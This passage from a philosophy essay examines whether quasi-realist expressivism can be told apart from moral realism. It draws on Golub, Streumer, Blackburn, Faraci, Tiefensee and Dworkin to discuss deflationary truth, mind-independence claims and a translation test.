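Golub objects that the proposal fails whichever way we understand representation. If representation means truth and reference in general, deflationists deny that it explains the meaning of any word, including "table". A deflationist expressivist would then fail to be a realist about tables for the same reason that she fails to be one about ethics, although she wanted to say that ethics is special.

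Representation could instead mean causal tracking. People apply "green" to grass because green things affect their eyes, and a deflationist can accept this as part of the explanation of what "green" means. Some realists hold a similar view of "wrong", on which the word picks out whatever property tends to cause people to apply it. But many non-naturalists, who think that wrongness is not part of the natural world, do not believe that it causes anything, so this test would exclude some of the most committed realists. Golub also considers a combined test, on which a realist explains moral meaning either by causal tracking or by some non-causal relation to moral properties, but argues that no non-causal relation will both cover the non-naturalists and be acceptable to a deflationist.

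Golub, who is drawn to quasi-realism, concludes that expressivism is compatible with genuine realism within a deflationary framework, but this conclusion depends on the framework. A realist who thinks reference explains the meaning of "grass" can say that expressivists leave this kind of explanation out of their account of "wrong". A deflationist will reject that description because she thinks reference explains nothing in either case. Whether the two disagree about ethics then depends on who is right about truth and reference, which they can't settle by thinking about moral questions such as whether stealing is wrong.

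The difficulty about non-naturalists can also count against them. If wrongness plays no part in explaining why people use the word "wrong" or what they mean by it, it is hard to see what non-naturalists add by insisting that wrongness exists. They may answer that they are claiming only that there are such facts, not offering a theory of meaning. But a quasi-realist can also say that there are such facts.

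### Two readings of "even if everyone approved"

The T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" does not tell us whether stealing would stop being wrong if people approved of it. Consider a sentence that does:

> Stealing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

This looks like the mark of a realist, since Joyce's robust realists add to ordinary realism the claim that moral facts do not depend on what people think of them. Blackburn, however, reads the sentence as a moral claim about which features of stealing make it wrong. Those features include the harm to the victim but not the approval of onlookers. Someone who thought that stealing would be fine if enough people cheered would have a bad moral outlook, and an expressivist can condemn that outlook like any other.

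Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, sets out attitudes that an expressivist might take three such claims to express:

| Claim | Attitude it expresses |
|---|---|
| We can be mistaken about whether something is wrong. | Approval of being willing to revise our disapproval when we learn something new |
| If one person thinks an act wrong and another thinks it right, at least one is mistaken. | Disapproval of one person approving and another disapproving of the same act in response to the same facts |
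| If we had not thought this act wrong, it would still have been wrong. | Disapproval of doing the act in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it |

Given the deflationary readings of "true" and "belief", the expressivist can add that each claim expresses a true belief.

Streumer then argues that a subjectivist can do the same. Suppose "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. To avoid implying that wrongness vanishes when the speaker's disapproval does, the subjectivist can treat the whole phrase "is such that if we had not thought it wrong, it would still have been wrong" as ascribing a different property, being something the speaker now disapproves of doing even in circumstances where she would not disapprove of it. Stealing has this property for anyone with a settled dislike of theft. Streumer concludes that the remaining difference between expressivists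 and such realists is unimportant.

If this works, the sentence about universal approval does not separate realists, expressivists and subjectivists from one another. But the subjectivist version has the drawback that it gives the long phrase a meaning of its own instead of building that meaning from the meanings of "if", "would" and "wrong", much as we could give "is a good actress" a clause of its own. Streumer holds that the assumptions behind this approach are defensible. Even so, a subjectivist who takes it needs a rule that produces the right meaning for every longer phrase containing "wrong", and expressivists have found such rules hard to write.

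A realist is likely to feel that Blackburn's reading changes the subject. We can ask which features of stealing make it wrong, but we can also ask why there are moral truths at all, and whether our attitudes are part of the explanation. Taken as an answer to the second question, "Stealing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is a claim about what morality is, and the realist wants the expressivist to reject that claim.

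### Does morality still depend on us?

In *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, Faraci (2017) quotes David Enoch's complaint that expressivists have to believe that "morality somehow depends on us", because on their view the ultimate explanation of why moral claims are true involves our feelings.

Quasi-realists reply by asking what needs explaining. On the deflationary view, to ask why it is true that stealing is wrong is just to ask why stealing is wrong, and the answer mentions victims and property, not feelings. If the question is why people think that stealing is wrong, the answer does mention feelings, but a realist also has to mention people's psychology to explain what they think. Enoch needs a third question, about what makes moral claims true over and above what makes stealing wrong, and a deflationist denies that there is one. The denial isn't evasive, since she says the same about "Caracas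 is the capital of Venezuela". But the reply will satisfy only people who already accept deflationism.

Faraci thinks complaints like Enoch's are hard to sustain, because expressivism is a view about moral thought and language and not, at least directly, about what there is. Faraci therefore restates the worry as one about what people can coherently think. If there is an objective truth about what to do, it should make sense to wonder whether there is one, and even to doubt that anything is right or wrong, just as students can wonder whether there is an external world without becoming sceptics.

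In this argument, a substantive claim is one that implies that the question of what to do has an answer. "Lying is wrong" is substantive, but "Nothing is wrong" seems not to be.

1. Every act is either wrong or not wrong.
2. If both "is wrong" and "is not wrong" made substantive claims, then whichever applied to an act, there would be an answer about what to do.
3. It would then be incoherent to doubt that there is any such answer.
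4. So if the doubt is coherent, only one of the two phrases can be substantive, and "Stealing is not wrong" must be something that a person can accept while thinking that no question about what to do has an answer.

To explain why "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong" conflict, expressivists usually say that the second also expresses an attitude, such as tolerance. On Schroeder's theory, to think that stealing is not wrong is to be for not blaming thieves. Someone who holds either view has therefore taken a stand on how to treat thieves, whereas someone who doubts all moral claims has not. Faraci argues that the prominent versions of expressivism cannot both explain the conflict and leave room for this doubt.

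Some expressivists may not want to leave room for the worry that nothing matters. Hare thought the worry made no sense, since to matter is to matter to somebody, and things plainly do. Faraci finds this hard to believe, given how common the worry is, but accepts that Hare might be right. Faraci also grants that the argument would be weaker if the doubter thought that "wrong" and "not wrong" both misfire, as "bald" and "not bald" may when applied to the present King of France. And the argument does not cover theorists like Ridge, who keep ordinary truth conditions and offer expressivism as an explanation of them. Against other expressivists, it has an advantage over Enoch's complaint because it does not depend on first agreeing what truth is.

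### Can anyone stand outside morality?

Dworkin held that philosophers who try to judge moral truth from outside morality never get outside it. As part of this claim, he charged emotivists with taking a moral position when they deny moral truth. He also counted "Abortion would still be wicked even if no one thought it was" as an ordinary moral judgment, as Blackburn does.

Tiefensee (2010), in *Expressivism, Minimalism and Moral Doctrines*, calls this the anti-Archimedean movement. The name comes from Dworkin, who called philosophers Archimedean if they wanted a standpoint outside ethics, as Archimedes wanted a place to stand to move the earth. Matthew Kramer later defended a similar view, arguing that claims about the objectivity of morality are themselves moral claims. Tiefensee observes that the movement gets much of its force from the deflationary view of truth. The T-schema turned Ayer's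 denial of moral truth into a moral opinion.

Quasi-realists seem to escape this challenge because they do not deny that there are moral truths. Tiefensee develops a stronger challenge, on which expressivism is itself a moral position even when it denies no moral truths. If so, expressivism would persuade only people who shared its moral outlook, and critics could reject it on moral grounds and conclude from its moral faults that it was false. Gibbard had said the opposite, that expressivism "is not a substantive theory of what's right and wrong" and studies moral judgments without making any.

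Tiefensee takes the challenge seriously but concludes that expressivists can meet it and keep the deflationary view of truth. This seems right, at least for the core of expressivism. "To think that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of stealing" is a claim about a state of mind, so a thief with no regrets and the judge who jails him can both accept it. A quasi-realist who adds that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought does make a moral claim, but she makes it as someone who condemns stealing, and her theory does not require her to condemn it.

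Dworkin's argument restricts how an expressivist can describe her disagreement with realists. She can't say that there are moral facts but no real ones "out there" in the world. If "real" has only its deflationary sense, she contradicts herself, and if it has a stronger sense, she is relying on a notion that she claims not to understand. She has to locate the difference between her view and realism in her account of moral thought, as Dreier and Simpson do.

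### What would show that a difference remains

To show that the two views differ, we would need a claim that realists accept and expressivists reject, in words that both sides understand. Rejecting that claim should not commit anyone to a moral opinion. "Stealing would be wrong even if everyone approved" fails because both sides accept it, and "There are robust moral properties" fails because many expressivists find it empty.

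A better candidate for the difference is translation. Streumer describes a case in which an act's failure to maximise happiness causes people in Susan's community to call it "wrong". In Fred's community, the cause is an act's failure to comply with Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. If, as some realists hold, a word picks out whatever property causes people to use it, Susan and Fred can both speak the truth when she says that an act is wrong and he says that it is not. An interpreter in Susan's community should then not translate Fred's word by hers. For an expressivist, both words express disapproval, so the translation is correct and Susan and Fred disagree. The two theories therefore disagree about whether a sentence that uses Susan's word to state the truth condition of Fred's claim is a genuine T-sentence.

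This separates expressivists from realists who rely on causes, provided that the realists accept the result. Most would rather not, since critics call them relativists because of it, and Streumer's argument is meant to show how they can avoid it. But a realist who copies the quasi-realist here gives up one of the few verdicts that set the two apart. The case also doesn't separate expressivists from non-naturalists.

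Another possible difference is in how moral judgment relates to action. Williamson argued in *Good as Usual* (2025) that people often use moral and other normative language to express truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, replies that even if this is so, factual knowledge of what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Someone could know that she ought to give her money away and still have to decide whether to give it. On Gibbard's theory, to judge that she ought to give it is already to plan to give it, so she has no further question. We can therefore ask whether someone who knew everything she ought to do could still sensibly wonder what to do. Realists who think that moral belief can move people by itself may say that she could not, agreeing with Gibbard against other realists.
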